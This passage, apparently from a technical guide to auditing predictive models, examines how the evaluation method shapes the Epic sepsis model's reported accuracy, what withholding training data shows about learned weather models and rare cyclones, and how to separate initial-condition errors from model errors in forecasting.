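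The model may also have performed worse at sites other than those it was built on. Epic built version 1 from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled later tests at other sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, meaning that chance explains almost none of the variation between the results. Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 in the background at their four health systems, where its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 1 has the same coefficients everywhere, so that range must come from differences in the patients, the inputs or the outcome data.

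These results don't show how much each cause contributed to the gap at Michigan. To find out, someone would have to score the same patients again with billing codes as the label, then remove the scores that followed treatment, changing one thing at a time.

### Counting patients or counting scores

The Epic model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, and researchers can evaluate it per visit or per score. Suppose a patient develops sepsis ten hours after arriving, and only one of the 40 scores before then crosses the threshold, an hour before the sepsis begins. If researchers count by visit, the model detected the case. If they instead treat each score as a forecast of sepsis within four hours, the last 16 scores should all have crossed the threshold, but only one did.

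Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to the same 31,951 hospitalisations, during which version 2 ran silently. Counting by patient gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every correct one. Counting by score, with an eight-hour horizon, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every correct one. The model and the label were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the method of evaluation.

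They argue that counting by patient makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, this method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alerts. For the others, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alert. Counting by patient can also make the model look less accurate than it is, because a patient who stays for a week without developing sepsis has hundreds of scores, and a single high one counts as a false alert.

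Tuttle and colleagues got the figure of 0.62 by calculating performance separately for each hour after admission and averaging the results. This compares patients who have been in hospital equally long, so giving higher scores in the first few hours, when most sepsis begins, doesn't in itself improve the result. Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 by score with the same horizon, but the two figures don't show that version 2 worked better at their hospitals, because the calculations differed and they had trained their copy on local patients, while Tufts used Epic's general version.

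Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alert can suppress a correct one later. Part of the problem is therefore how the hospital uses the scores, which it can change without modifying the model.

### What the four health systems show

The largest published test of version 2, a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, covers 227,091 hospital encounters. Every health system in the study had adjusted the model to its own past patients.

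| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC by encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC by score, whole stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Scores per patient (median) | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alarms at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases excluded by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
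| Cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

The unit of evaluation affects the hospitals' ranking as well as their results. Emory ranks above Oregon when researchers count by encounter but below it when they count by score. Part of the reason may be the number of scores per patient. If each score of a patient without sepsis had an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 10% for a patient with 11 scores and 61% for a patient with 93. A patient's real scores resemble one another, so the effect must be smaller, but it still puts hospitals with long stays at a disadvantage in counts by encounter.

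Choosing a local threshold deals with the spread from 14 to 37, but it can't make up for Michigan's weaker AUROC. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each hospital, 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis still triggered a false alarm, compared with 4% at MetroHealth.

The cases excluded under the first-hour rule suggest a problem with missing inputs. The study left out patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count, which removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients count as misses, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Faster blood tests might help these patients, but better decision trees would not if they needed the same blood count.

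Wong and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining variation comes from the patients. The model did better where more cases began in the emergency department, and worse at Michigan and Oregon, whose data came only from large specialist hospitals with longer stays. Four health systems are too few to separate these influences reliably, but results from Mass General Brigham support the explanation. All its hospitals used the same trained copy of the model, yet for Sepsis-3 within eight hours, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

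Nearly all intensive care patients have abnormal readings, which makes them harder for any method to tell apart, so a lower figure there doesn't necessarily mean that the model is at fault. To find out, an auditor could check whether doctors or a simpler score do better on the same patients.

Local adjustment does not seem to be essential for ranking patients. Tufts used the general version and got a patient-level AUROC of 0.86, within the range of 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic reported for the three health systems where it developed the model. Other differences between the studies could obscure a benefit from local adjustment.

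### Finding the cases that an average hides

Suppose a model misses 36 of 900 common events (4%) and 60 of 100 rare ones (60%). Its overall miss rate is 96 in 1,000, or 9.6%, which describes neither group. If rare events grew from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall rate would rise to 20.8%, even if the model still missed 4% of common events and 60% of rare ones.

The figures from Mass General Brigham are a real example of this. There, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and these included only 6% of the sepsis cases. The model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up 74% of the sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher partly because it includes many easy comparisons between seriously ill patients and people who were well enough to go home.

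Tuttle and colleagues divided their patients by age, with the same alarm threshold of 25 for everyone.

| Age | Sepsis cases | Cases missed | False alarms among patients without sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 65% | 0.8% | 0.87 |
| 34–69 | 445 | 41% | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 33% | 32.2% | 0.75 |

The model needs different fixes for the youngest and oldest patients. It ranks young patients well but misses most of their sepsis, so the threshold is probably too high for them, and lowering it would add few false alarms at first. Patients over 69 accounted for 24% of the hospitalisations but about 61% of the false alarms. Raising their threshold would reduce the false alarms but add misses, because the model is worse at separating septic patients from others at that age. Improving the ranking for this group would require better inputs or a better model, and may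 not be possible.

#### Automated searches

Auditors can't think of every group worth checking, so they sometimes use a program to search for groups on which the model does poorly. The program records which events the model missed, sorts the events into groups by attributes such as age, ward and time of day, and ranks the groups by miss rate. Auditors can also fit a small decision tree to predict the model's mistakes. The tree splits the cases where the miss rates differ most, and each endpoint is a group with a readable description, such as "over 69, admitted at night".

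Ten yes-or-no attributes give 20 groups defined by one attribute and 180 defined by two, or 200 in total. If the model is equally good at all of them and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, about 10 will look significantly worse by chance. With 50 events in each of 200 independent groups and a true miss rate of 10% everywhere, the worst group will typically have an observed miss rate of about 22%.

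The auditor can require stronger evidence for each group. Dividing the 5% level by 200 gives 0.025%, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but a test that strict will miss many groups that really are weak. Alternatively, the auditor can search one set of cases and test the findings on another. Suppose 5 of the 200 groups really are worse and a test at the 5% level detects 80% of such groups. The search will produce about 4 real findings and 10 false ones. A second test on new cases will leave about 3 of the real findings and most likely none or one of the false ones.

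Groups with very few cases need particular care. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 1,397 patients entered hospital through obstetrics, and one of them had sepsis by the ASE definition. The AUROC for this group was 0.04 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.05), much worse than guessing, so a program that ranked groups by AUROC would put this one at or near the bottom. But the interval is narrow only because the calculation compares that single case with many patients without sepsis, and it does not show how the model would score the next septic patient. By the Sepsis-3 definition the group also had one case, and the AUROC was 0.80.

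A search is also limited to the attributes in the data. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, apart from those that tracked the rate of sepsis, but they looked at each attribute separately. This could miss a weakness confined to elderly women, for example, because their results would be averaged with those of younger women or elderly men.

### Withholding events from training

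If a model does badly on one kind of event, the training data may have contained too few examples. Counting the examples can suggest this, but a stronger test is to compare models trained with and without such events.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an early learned weather model. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. The researchers prepared five sets of training data from ERA5 for 1979 to 2015:

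- the full record
- the record without any moment when pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5
- a record of the same reduced size that kept the strong cyclones and lost other moments at random
- the record without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

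The researchers trained 25 networks, five on each of five training sets, with different random starting weights. They tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this threshold corresponds roughly to Category 5.

Networks trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though they tended to make them too weak. Networks trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks forecast that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a day, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm. Only a few forecasts reached 970 hPa, and those had become numerically unstable.

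The comparison locates the fault well because the other sets of data rule out alternatives. Networks trained on the randomly reduced record did about as well as those trained on the full one, so the amount of data was not the cause. Failure to learn the balance between wind and pressure around a cyclone, an important physical relationship, was not the cause either, because the full-record networks and those trained without strong cyclones both got it wrong near the storm's centre. Restoring the strong cyclones to the training data removed most of the error.

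The problem did not show up in ordinary scores. The networks trained without strong cyclones were as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and they predicted the tracks of the strongest storms about as well.

#### What transferred between oceans

Networks trained without one ocean basin's strong cyclones did much better in that basin than networks trained without strong cyclones from any basin. They forecast that all the test storms in that basin would strengthen, and many of the pressures they forecast were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they matched the networks trained on the full record. They were less accurate on the rest, perhaps because their training data included fewer strong cyclones overall. The western Pacific accounted for about half of the strong cyclones removed in the global experiment.

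To help a model forecast strong tropical cyclones, the storms in its training data have to work in a similar way. Storms outside the tropics often have pressures below 988 hPa, and the training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained plenty of them. They didn't help the model, presumably because they draw their energy from a different source than tropical cyclones do and combine wind and pressure differently.

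The same distinction explains a successful forecast. In April 2024 a storm over Dubai brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 km across. The highest figure for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, both forecast a peak above 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm.

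The training data for two of the models contained many storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that were of the same type as the Dubai storm and had as much rain or more. The researchers conclude that the models had learned from these storms, a process they call translocation, and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. The evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment because retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch would have cost too much. The researchers instead fine-tuned a model on altered data and traced which regions influenced the forecast for Dubai.

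An auditor who wants to know whether an event lies outside a model's training data should therefore look for similar events worldwide.

#### How far the cyclone result extends

Sun and colleagues tested one model on one type of event. They expect other learned weather models to have the same limitation because those models learn in much the same way. But heatwaves or heavy rain might be easier to extrapolate from weaker examples.

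Newer models forecast cyclones better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three machine-learning ensembles on 178 cyclones. One, FGN, beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on track scores for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But track scores would not have exposed FourCastNet's weakness either. A good record on recent cyclones also doesn't show that a model can extrapolate, unless some of those cyclones were stronger than anything similar in its training data.

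Better data can improve forecasts of cyclone intensity. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a learned model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as on global weather data. It forecast intensity better than specialised regional models did, though its input grid was far coarser. This suggests that a coarse grid did not hold back earlier global models. The result doesn't show that the new model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its database.

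#### Designing a test with landmark events

A practical version of the experiment is to choose a few famous disasters in advance and have the developer train the model without them. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) tests StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms, on Hurricane Harvey, which was left out of its training data. For each withheld storm, StormGen received the initial rainfall and a general description of extreme storms drawn from its training data, and generated 32 versions. The inputs did not include the real storm's duration or intensity, which would have given away part of the answer.

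The test measures different things depending on which other events the developer withholds. If only Harvey is missing, the model can still learn from similar hurricanes, as the models did for Dubai. This fairly tests whether it can forecast the next storm of a familiar kind. To test extrapolation, the developer has to remove every similar event of comparable strength, wherever it happened.

Standard collections of past disasters take less work to use because the model doesn't have to be retrained. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) provides one, with case studies of several kinds of dangerous weather. The auditor still has to compare the dates of the cases with each model's training period. GraphCast's training data, for instance, included Hurricane Harvey, which struck in August 2017, so a good forecast of Harvey would be little evidence that the model can forecast new storms.

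Retraining takes a lot of computing time even for a small model. One FourCastNet network took about seven days on four graphics processors, so the 25 networks needed some 700 processor-days. The result also doesn't apply directly to the operational model, because that model was trained on the withheld events. If the retrained networks fail, the training procedure does not extrapolate to such events, and a weather service should not rely on the operational model alone when a storm is more extreme than any similar storm in its training data.

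## Separating errors in the input from errors in the model

A weather forecast can go wrong because its initial condition was wrong, or because the model produced a bad forecast from a good one. More observations would help correct the initial condition but do little for a faulty model, which may need retraining. After a few days both kinds of error have grown and mixed, so the final error doesn't show which kind caused it. But weather services can rerun an old forecast with a different initial condition or a different model, and compare each version with the weather that followed.

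### Swapping initial conditions between models

If service A's forecasts are worse than service B's, researchers can run A's model from B's initial conditions. If A's forecasts become as good as B's, the initial conditions caused the difference. If they don't improve, A's model caused it.

Magnusson, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations*, tried this with three physics models. ECMWF's model and the American GFS each started from their own centre's initial conditions, while an experimental American model, fvGFS, started from both sets in separate runs. The researchers compared forecasts from every fifth day of a year. They scored forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, a standard guide to large-scale weather, against the UK Met Office's estimate to avoid favouring either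 centre.

Five to seven days ahead, fvGFS with ECMWF's initial conditions did about as well as ECMWF's own model in each hemisphere, and both did better than the forecasts from American initial conditions. The initial conditions therefore explained most of the difference in typical error. But the average bias came mostly from the model, so an auditor could blame either the initial conditions or the model, depending on which measure of error they chose.

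The method also works on a single bad forecast. In March 2016, one of ECMWF's six-day forecasts for Europe failed badly. The fvGFS model made a similar error when started from ECMWF's initial condition and a much smaller one when started from the American initial condition, so the error came mainly from ECMWF's initial condition.

Swapping initial conditions can explain only the difference between two systems, not an error they share. The initial condition also depends partly on a model, because each centre makes it by correcting a short forecast from its own model with new observations. A fault in ECMWF's model can therefore reach fvGFS through the initial condition. And a model may need time to adjust to another centre's initial conditions. In the first six hours of the forecast, fvGFS had its largest rainfall bias when it started from ECMWF's initial conditions.

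#### A swap between two learned models

Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning*, used a swap to find out why one learned model, Nested-EAGLE, was better than another of almost the same design, ML-GFS-Base. ML-GFS-Base learned only from global GFS data, while Nested-EAGLE learned from finer regional data over the United States and GFS data elsewhere. Near the ground, the regional initial conditions had errors 30–48% smaller than the global ones. Over the United States, Nested-EAGLE's wind forecasts three days ahead were more accurate than ML-GFS-Base's one day ahead.

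Nested-EAGLE's lead might have come from its better initial conditions or from something it had learned. When the researchers swapped the initial conditions, both models' wind errors returned to their usual levels within one six-hour step, so the better conditions did not help ML-GFS-Base and the worse ones hardly hurt Nested-EAGLE. Temperature errors took slightly longer to recover, mostly because the swap also changed the models' maps of ground height.

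The advantage therefore lay in the weights, which had been learned from the regional training data. To repair ML-GFS-Base, its developers would have to retrain it on better data. ML-GFS-Base had learned to produce states that resembled GFS data, so it may have turned the better initial conditions back into something like the worse ones. Initial conditions could still matter for other models.

#### Telling a bad start from fast growth

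The way an error grows is another clue. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, write the error at time t as:

‖δx_t‖ ≈ ‖δx₀‖ e^((λ + δλ)t)

Here δx₀ is the error in the initial condition, λ is the rate at which the atmosphere amplifies errors, and δλ is the extra growth that the model adds. The atmosphere alone is estimated to roughly double errors every day. If the initial condition has twice the usual error, the forecast will have twice the usual error at every later time, which is the error a usual forecast would have one day later. If a model fault instead makes errors grow by a factor of 2.2 a day, the forecast starts with the usual error, but its error is 10% larger than usual after one day and 61% larger after five.

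HealDA is a learned system that produces initial conditions directly from observations. Gupta and colleagues used these conditions to start three learned weather models, without retraining them, and compared the results with forecasts started from ERA5. Errors grew at nearly the same rate in both sets of forecasts, and the HealDA forecasts were less than a day behind in skill. The difference in skill therefore came mainly from HealDA's initial conditions.

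The formula is a simplification because it gives no error when the initial condition is perfect, although a faulty model would still make mistakes. Slow error growth doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model can slow the growth of its measured error by blurring its forecasts. Gupta and colleagues found that small changes in the scoring method could shift a model's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours, which is as large as the loss they were measuring.

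### Relaxation: replacing one region with the truth

A swap changes the initial condition everywhere at once. To find out which region matters, researchers can use relaxation, also called nudging. They replace the forecast in one region with the true state as the forecast runs, and measure how much it improves elsewhere. Perkan and colleagues use this formula at every step:

X = Λ X_forecast + (1 − Λ) X_true

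The model's forecast is kept where the weight Λ is 1 and replaced by the true value where Λ is 0. Near the edge of the region, Λ lies between 0 and 1, which avoids a sudden jump. For example, a forecast of 10°C, a true value of 14°C and a Λ of 0.25 give 13°C. The model takes the blended state as its input for the next step.

Perkan and colleagues applied this to their neural network, ConvCastNet, treating ERA5 as the truth. They wanted to know which regions limit forecasts for the mid-latitudes, which include most of Europe and the United States.

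- Tropics: after eight days, the benefit had spread only 10–15° of latitude beyond the corrected region. Some places further away improved by up to 5%, but these gains were not statistically significant.
- Boundary layer, the air nearest the ground: this correction helped the mid-latitudes most. The benefit spread upwards to the jet stream, especially over the oceans, and after about eight days it had substantially improved the stratosphere too.
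- Stratosphere: the benefit moved down into the weather below over several days. It was smaller than the gain from the boundary layer and depended strongly on where the researchers placed the stratosphere's lower edge.

Correcting the boundary layer also made some forecasts worse, notably those of pressure patterns high above the tropics. This may be because errors near the ground had been offsetting errors higher up.

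ConvCastNet has a coarse grid of 3° (about 330 km at the equator), compared with 0.25° for the main version of GraphCast. It also covers only the lower part of the stratosphere. Perkan and colleagues expect that a finer grid would not change the tropical result much, because small disturbances tend to stay trapped near the equator. Nobody can be sure that the results apply to GraphCast without repeating the experiment on it.

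Relaxation also exaggerates how much a better model could improve the forecast. It removes errors that rise into the stratosphere from below, which better modelling of the stratosphere would not prevent. It also cannot separate errors in the input from errors in the model, because it removes both the region's initial error and any error that the model adds there later. Magnusson and colleagues therefore regard it as a guide to where an error came from, not to its cause. An auditor could learn more by also correcting the region only at the start, in a separate forecast. If this gave most of the improvement seen with relaxation, the region's initial condition would probably be the main source of the error.

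### The gradient of the error

Relaxation requires a new set of forecasts for every region, but one calculation can cover all the inputs of a neural network. Training works out how the error changes with each weight, and the same backward calculation can continue to the inputs. Perkan and colleagues define the error E as the sum of the absolute differences between the true and forecast values in a chosen area. Its gradient with respect to the initial condition S₀ is:

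∂E/∂S₀ = −Σ sign(true − forecast) × ∂(forecast)/∂S₀

The truth determines only the sign of each term in this formula. The size of each term depends on how strongly the forecast responds to the input, and a correct input can still have a strong influence.

Suppose a model forecasts 5a + b from two measurements. The true values are a = 2 and b = 3, and the outcome is 13, but someone records b as 7, so the forecast is 17. The forecast's gradient is 5 for a and 1 for b, although the error is in b. Reducing a to 1.2 would also give the right forecast. If both recorded values were correct and the model should have subtracted 4, the gradient would be the same, so it can't distinguish this input error from this model error.

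Perkan and colleagues calculated the gradient for a forecast of Hurricane Ian that started on 23 September 2022. Up to eight days ahead, the error was most sensitive to winds over the Caribbean. At ten and twelve days, the sensitive area spread to the Pacific, Asia and Europe. Shifting the jet stream slightly south in the initial condition would have improved the forecast, but that is no evidence that the jet stream was really further south.

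The gradient is still useful for deciding where to take more measurements or which records to check first. Attributing the error to an input requires separate evidence that the input's value was wrong. Explanation methods apply much the same calculation to the forecast instead of its error.

### Correcting the input until the forecast is right

Researchers can also use the gradient to change the input. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, ran GraphCast, moved its initial condition slightly against the gradient of the error, and repeated this hundreds of times. This is gradient descent, as in training, but applied to the input while the weights stay fixed. It works only in hindsight, because computing the error requires knowing what weather followed.

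Correcting GraphCast's initial conditions reduced its error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77%, across 732 start times in 2020. The same corrected conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%, on the fourth day. Initial conditions closer to the real atmosphere should have helped both models, so much of the correction was probably compensating for faults in GraphCast. The 86% reduction therefore probably overstates how much of GraphCast's error came from its initial conditions.

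In their earlier study of a single heatwave, in the Pacific Northwest in June 2021, they had concluded that model error mattered little after finding that the corrected initial condition improved both models' ten-day forecasts by similar amounts. That conclusion did not hold in the larger sample.

### Correcting the input and the weights

*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) then let the model's weights change too. It used a 1° version of GraphCast and 36 start dates, three from each month of 2017. ERA5 supplied both the initial conditions and the data treated as truth.

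They corrected the weights by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which engineers developed to adjust large language models cheaply. LoRA leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds a correction to it:

W_new = W + cBA

A and B are tables much smaller than W, and c is a constant. If W has 500 rows and 500 columns, it contains 250,000 weights. A rank-2 correction uses only 2,000 adjustable numbers, because B has 500 rows and 2 columns and A has 2 rows and 500 columns. For GraphCast, the rank-2 correction had about 180,000 adjustable numbers, while the correction to the initial condition had 10.8 million.

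Vonich and Hakim fitted separate corrections for each start date. They measured success by GraphCast's training loss, a weighted squared error, averaged over ten days.

| What they corrected | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| Initial condition only | 79% |
| Weights only | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| Weights only, with a new correction for each forecast day | 87% |

These figures show how much of the error can be removed by correcting the initial condition or the weights, not how much of it each one caused. They add up to 155% because a correction in one place can make up for a fault in the other. Suppose a model moves every storm 100 km too far east. Starting a storm 100 km too far west will give the right forecast, even though the original starting position was correct.

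A correction to one table of GraphCast's weights, made by adjusting just 1,536 numbers, reduced the error on day ten by 71%. That table is unlikely to have caused most of the error. More probably, small changes early in a forecast have such large effects later that gradient descent can find many ways to steer the forecast towards a known outcome.

#### Changing the balance between them

When they corrected both, Vonich and Hakim could make either correction dominate by adding a penalty for the size of each:

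J = loss + λ_IC × (size of input correction) + λ_W × (size of weight correction)

They tried 11 settings covering the full range, from one where changes to the weights produced nearly all of the improvement to one where changes to the initial condition did. The full formula also has a term that discourages small-scale noise in the initial condition. The average reduction in the error of the 500 hPa height stayed between 74% and about 80% across all 11 settings. As in the earlier example of two weights multiplied together, they could not tell from the forecast score whether to change the weights or the initial condition.

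They had expected the corrected initial conditions to help Pangu-Weather most at an intermediate setting, where changes to the weights could account for GraphCast's own faults. Instead, Pangu-Weather's average gain rose steadily from zero to 13% as more of the correction went into the initial condition. Over the second half of the range, GraphCast's gain from the corrected initial condition alone rose from 29% to 75%, while Pangu-Weather's rose only from 8% to 13%. Most of the extra correction therefore helped only GraphCast.

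### A second model as referee

The researchers next used Pangu-Weather to decide which input corrections to keep. A real error in the initial condition should harm both models' forecasts, whereas a change that helps only GraphCast is more likely to be hiding one of GraphCast's faults. At each step, they applied these rules:

- If changing the initial condition improved both models' forecasts, they kept the change.
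- If it improved only GraphCast's, they rejected it and changed GraphCast's weights instead.
- Otherwise they changed neither.

Pangu-Weather received the corrected initial condition but not the change to GraphCast's weights. In the first 200 steps for each date, 17% of the proposals changed the initial condition, 45% changed the weights and 38% changed nothing.

The table below shows the average reductions in 500 hPa height error over ten days when the model runs from the corrected initial condition with its original weights. The 79% in the table matches the earlier reduction in loss only by coincidence.

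| | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% | 64 points |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% | 10 points |

The gap narrowed mainly because GraphCast's gain fell by 48 points, while Pangu-Weather's rose by only 7. Stopping the correction early would also have reduced GraphCast's gain, and on half of the dates, the method without the referee, stopped at the best moment, helped Pangu-Weather more than the method with the referee did. The narrower gap is therefore only moderate evidence that the referee made the initial conditions more accurate.

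GraphCast's gain rose back from 31% to 75% when it also used the corrected weights. Vonich and Hakim infer that the referee moved the compensation for GraphCast's faults from the initial condition to the weights.

However, the corrected weights did little by themselves. With the original initial condition, they improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse on the fifth. Fixing a real fault in the model should also improve forecasts that start from the original initial condition, unless errors in that condition had been masking the fault. The experiment therefore didn't locate a fault in the weights.

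The second model also can't reveal errors that it shares with the first. Both were trained on ERA5, which was also used as the truth in this experiment, so a bias in ERA5 could go undetected. Checking the corrected initial conditions against independent observations would provide stronger evidence, as would adding other kinds of models.

Overfitting is also a problem, because each correction was fitted to one known outcome. Vonich and Hakim say they can't tell where a physically meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. They also question their earlier view that GraphCast's skill at 30 days, after correction, shows that the atmosphere is predictable that far ahead. Trying each weight correction on other dates would be a useful check. A correction should help on many of them if it fixes a persistent fault in GraphCast, but not if it only fits a single outcome.

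### Physics-based forecasting has the same problem

Weather centres faced this ambiguity long before learned models. They produce initial conditions by data assimilation, which combines a short forecast, called the first guess, with new observations. A common method, 4D-Var, looks for the starting state x₀ that minimises the following quantity, as Lawless, in *Accounting for model error in variational data assimilation*, sets it out:

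J(x₀) = ½ (x₀ − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x₀ − x_b) + ½ Σ (Hᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)ᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹ (Hᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where xᵢ₊₁ = Mᵢ(xᵢ)

The first term penalises departures from the first guess x_b, and B describes how uncertain that guess is. The second penalises disagreement with the observations yᵢ, whose uncertainty is Rᵢ. Hᵢ converts the model's state into what the instruments would measure. The last line requires the state to follow the model M exactly. Since this version treats the model as perfect, it attributes any disagreement to errors in the starting state or the observations.

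If the model is wrong, the new starting state can compensate for its error, much as GraphCast's did. *Handling errors in four-dimensional variational data assimilation* (2022) calls this a "hidden mechanism" that corrects both kinds of error at once. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2005 study by Isaksen and colleagues in which different ways of measuring the error led to very different corrections with similar benefits. Those corrections often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse, which would be odd if they had brought the starting state closer to the truth.

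#### How prior assumptions divide the blame

Weak-constraint 4D-Var treats the model's error as another unknown to estimate. This alone doesn't distinguish model errors from input errors, so forecasters also have to specify in advance the likely size and pattern of each kind of error.

Suppose the first guess for the temperature at noon is 10°C, and the model forecasts no change by one o'clock. An accurate thermometer then reads 13°C at one. If the noon guess was too low by a and the model missed warming of q, then a + q must equal 3. The method chooses the values that minimise a²/σ_a² + q²/σ_q², where σ_a and σ_q are the sizes that the forecaster considers typical for each error.

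| Typical error in first guess | Typical error in model | Correction to noon temperature | Correction to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0°C | 3.0°C | 0°C |
| 1°C | 1°C | 1.5°C | 1.5°C |
| 1°C | 2°C | 0.6°C | 2.4°C |

In the first row, the forecaster assumes the model is perfect, so q must be zero. All three rows fit the thermometer reading exactly, and their differences come only from the prior assumptions.

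A second reading can help if the forecaster also assumes that the model makes the same error every hour. A reading of 16°C at two o'clock would then mean that the noon temperature was right and the model predicts 3°C too little warming each hour. A reading of 13°C would mean that the model was right and the noon temperature was 3°C too low. But if the model predicted 3°C too little warming in the first hour and made no error in the second, the reading would also be 13°C, and the forecaster would wrongly blame the noon temperature.

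Bonavita's *Exploring the structure of time-correlated model errors* (2021) reports that ECMWF's system estimates model error by assuming it stays constant over a 12-hour window. In July 2020, ECMWF used this correction only in the stratosphere, above the 100 hPa level, and Bonavita considered the approach less reasonable lower down. ECMWF also separates errors by spatial scale. Its diagnostics suggested that the model's errors formed larger patterns than errors in the first guess.

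Trémolet's *Model-error estimation in 4D-Var* (2007) shows that forecasters can't validly use their estimates of uncertainty in the first guess in place of the pattern of uncertainty in the model. If the assumed pattern is wrong, 4D-Var can still fit the observations well while attributing errors to the wrong source.

### Rerunning a hospital forecast

In the simplest of these experiments, a hospital can correct a recorded input and run the forecast again. Suppose the alarm threshold is 15%, and a typing mistake makes the temperature look average for the patient with the 18% forecast from the small sepsis network. The network then forecasts a risk of 12% and raises no alarm, and the patient develops sepsis. Correcting the temperature returns the forecast to 18%, which is high enough to raise the alarm, so the typing mistake caused the miss.

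But for some patients with a slow heart rate, the same network lowers its forecast as the temperature rises. If one of these patients has sepsis and the recorded temperature is too low, correcting it makes the forecast worse, which suggests a fault in the network.

The correction has to come from an independent record, such as the laboratory's own log. As the GraphCast experiments showed, someone who already knows the outcome can often find an input that gives the right forecast, even if the model is at fault. Auditors should also correct the records of patients who did not develop sepsis. Otherwise they will count the misses that the corrections prevent but not the false alarms that the corrections add.

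If a blood count came back two hours after the forecast, adding it to the input shows how much a faster test might help, but it doesn't show that the original record was wrong.

Hospitals that have adjusted the same model to their own patients could also swap copies. If Michigan's patients got equally poor forecasts from MetroHealth's copy of the Epic model, Michigan's adjustment would be an unlikely cause. The hospitals would first have to make sure that both copies received inputs with the same units and definitions.

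The gradient is less useful for version 2 of the Epic model. Its decision trees give a score that stays constant until an input crosses a cut-off and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Auditors would instead have to change each input by a realistic amount and recalculate the score.

Hospitals also have no equivalent of ERA5 for estimating a patient's whole condition. They can correct a value only if someone measured it properly elsewhere, and even a correct value may not help a model that learned from faulty ones. If a ward's thermometers read half a degree low throughout the training period, a model for that ward may have learned to allow for the error. Replacing the thermometers could then make the model's forecasts worse until the hospital retrains it.

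## What explanation methods and internal features can show

An auditor who has checked the data and the inputs may still suspect the learned function, and reading its weights one at a time does not help. Researchers have two main kinds of tool for examining it. Attribution methods score how much each input contributed to one output. Sparse autoencoders break the activity inside a network into parts that may correspond to something recognisable, such as a cyclone. Both can suggest where a fault might be, but researchers need further experiments to confirm it.

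### Three ways to score an input

Saliency is the gradient of the output f with respect to each input:

saliencyᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

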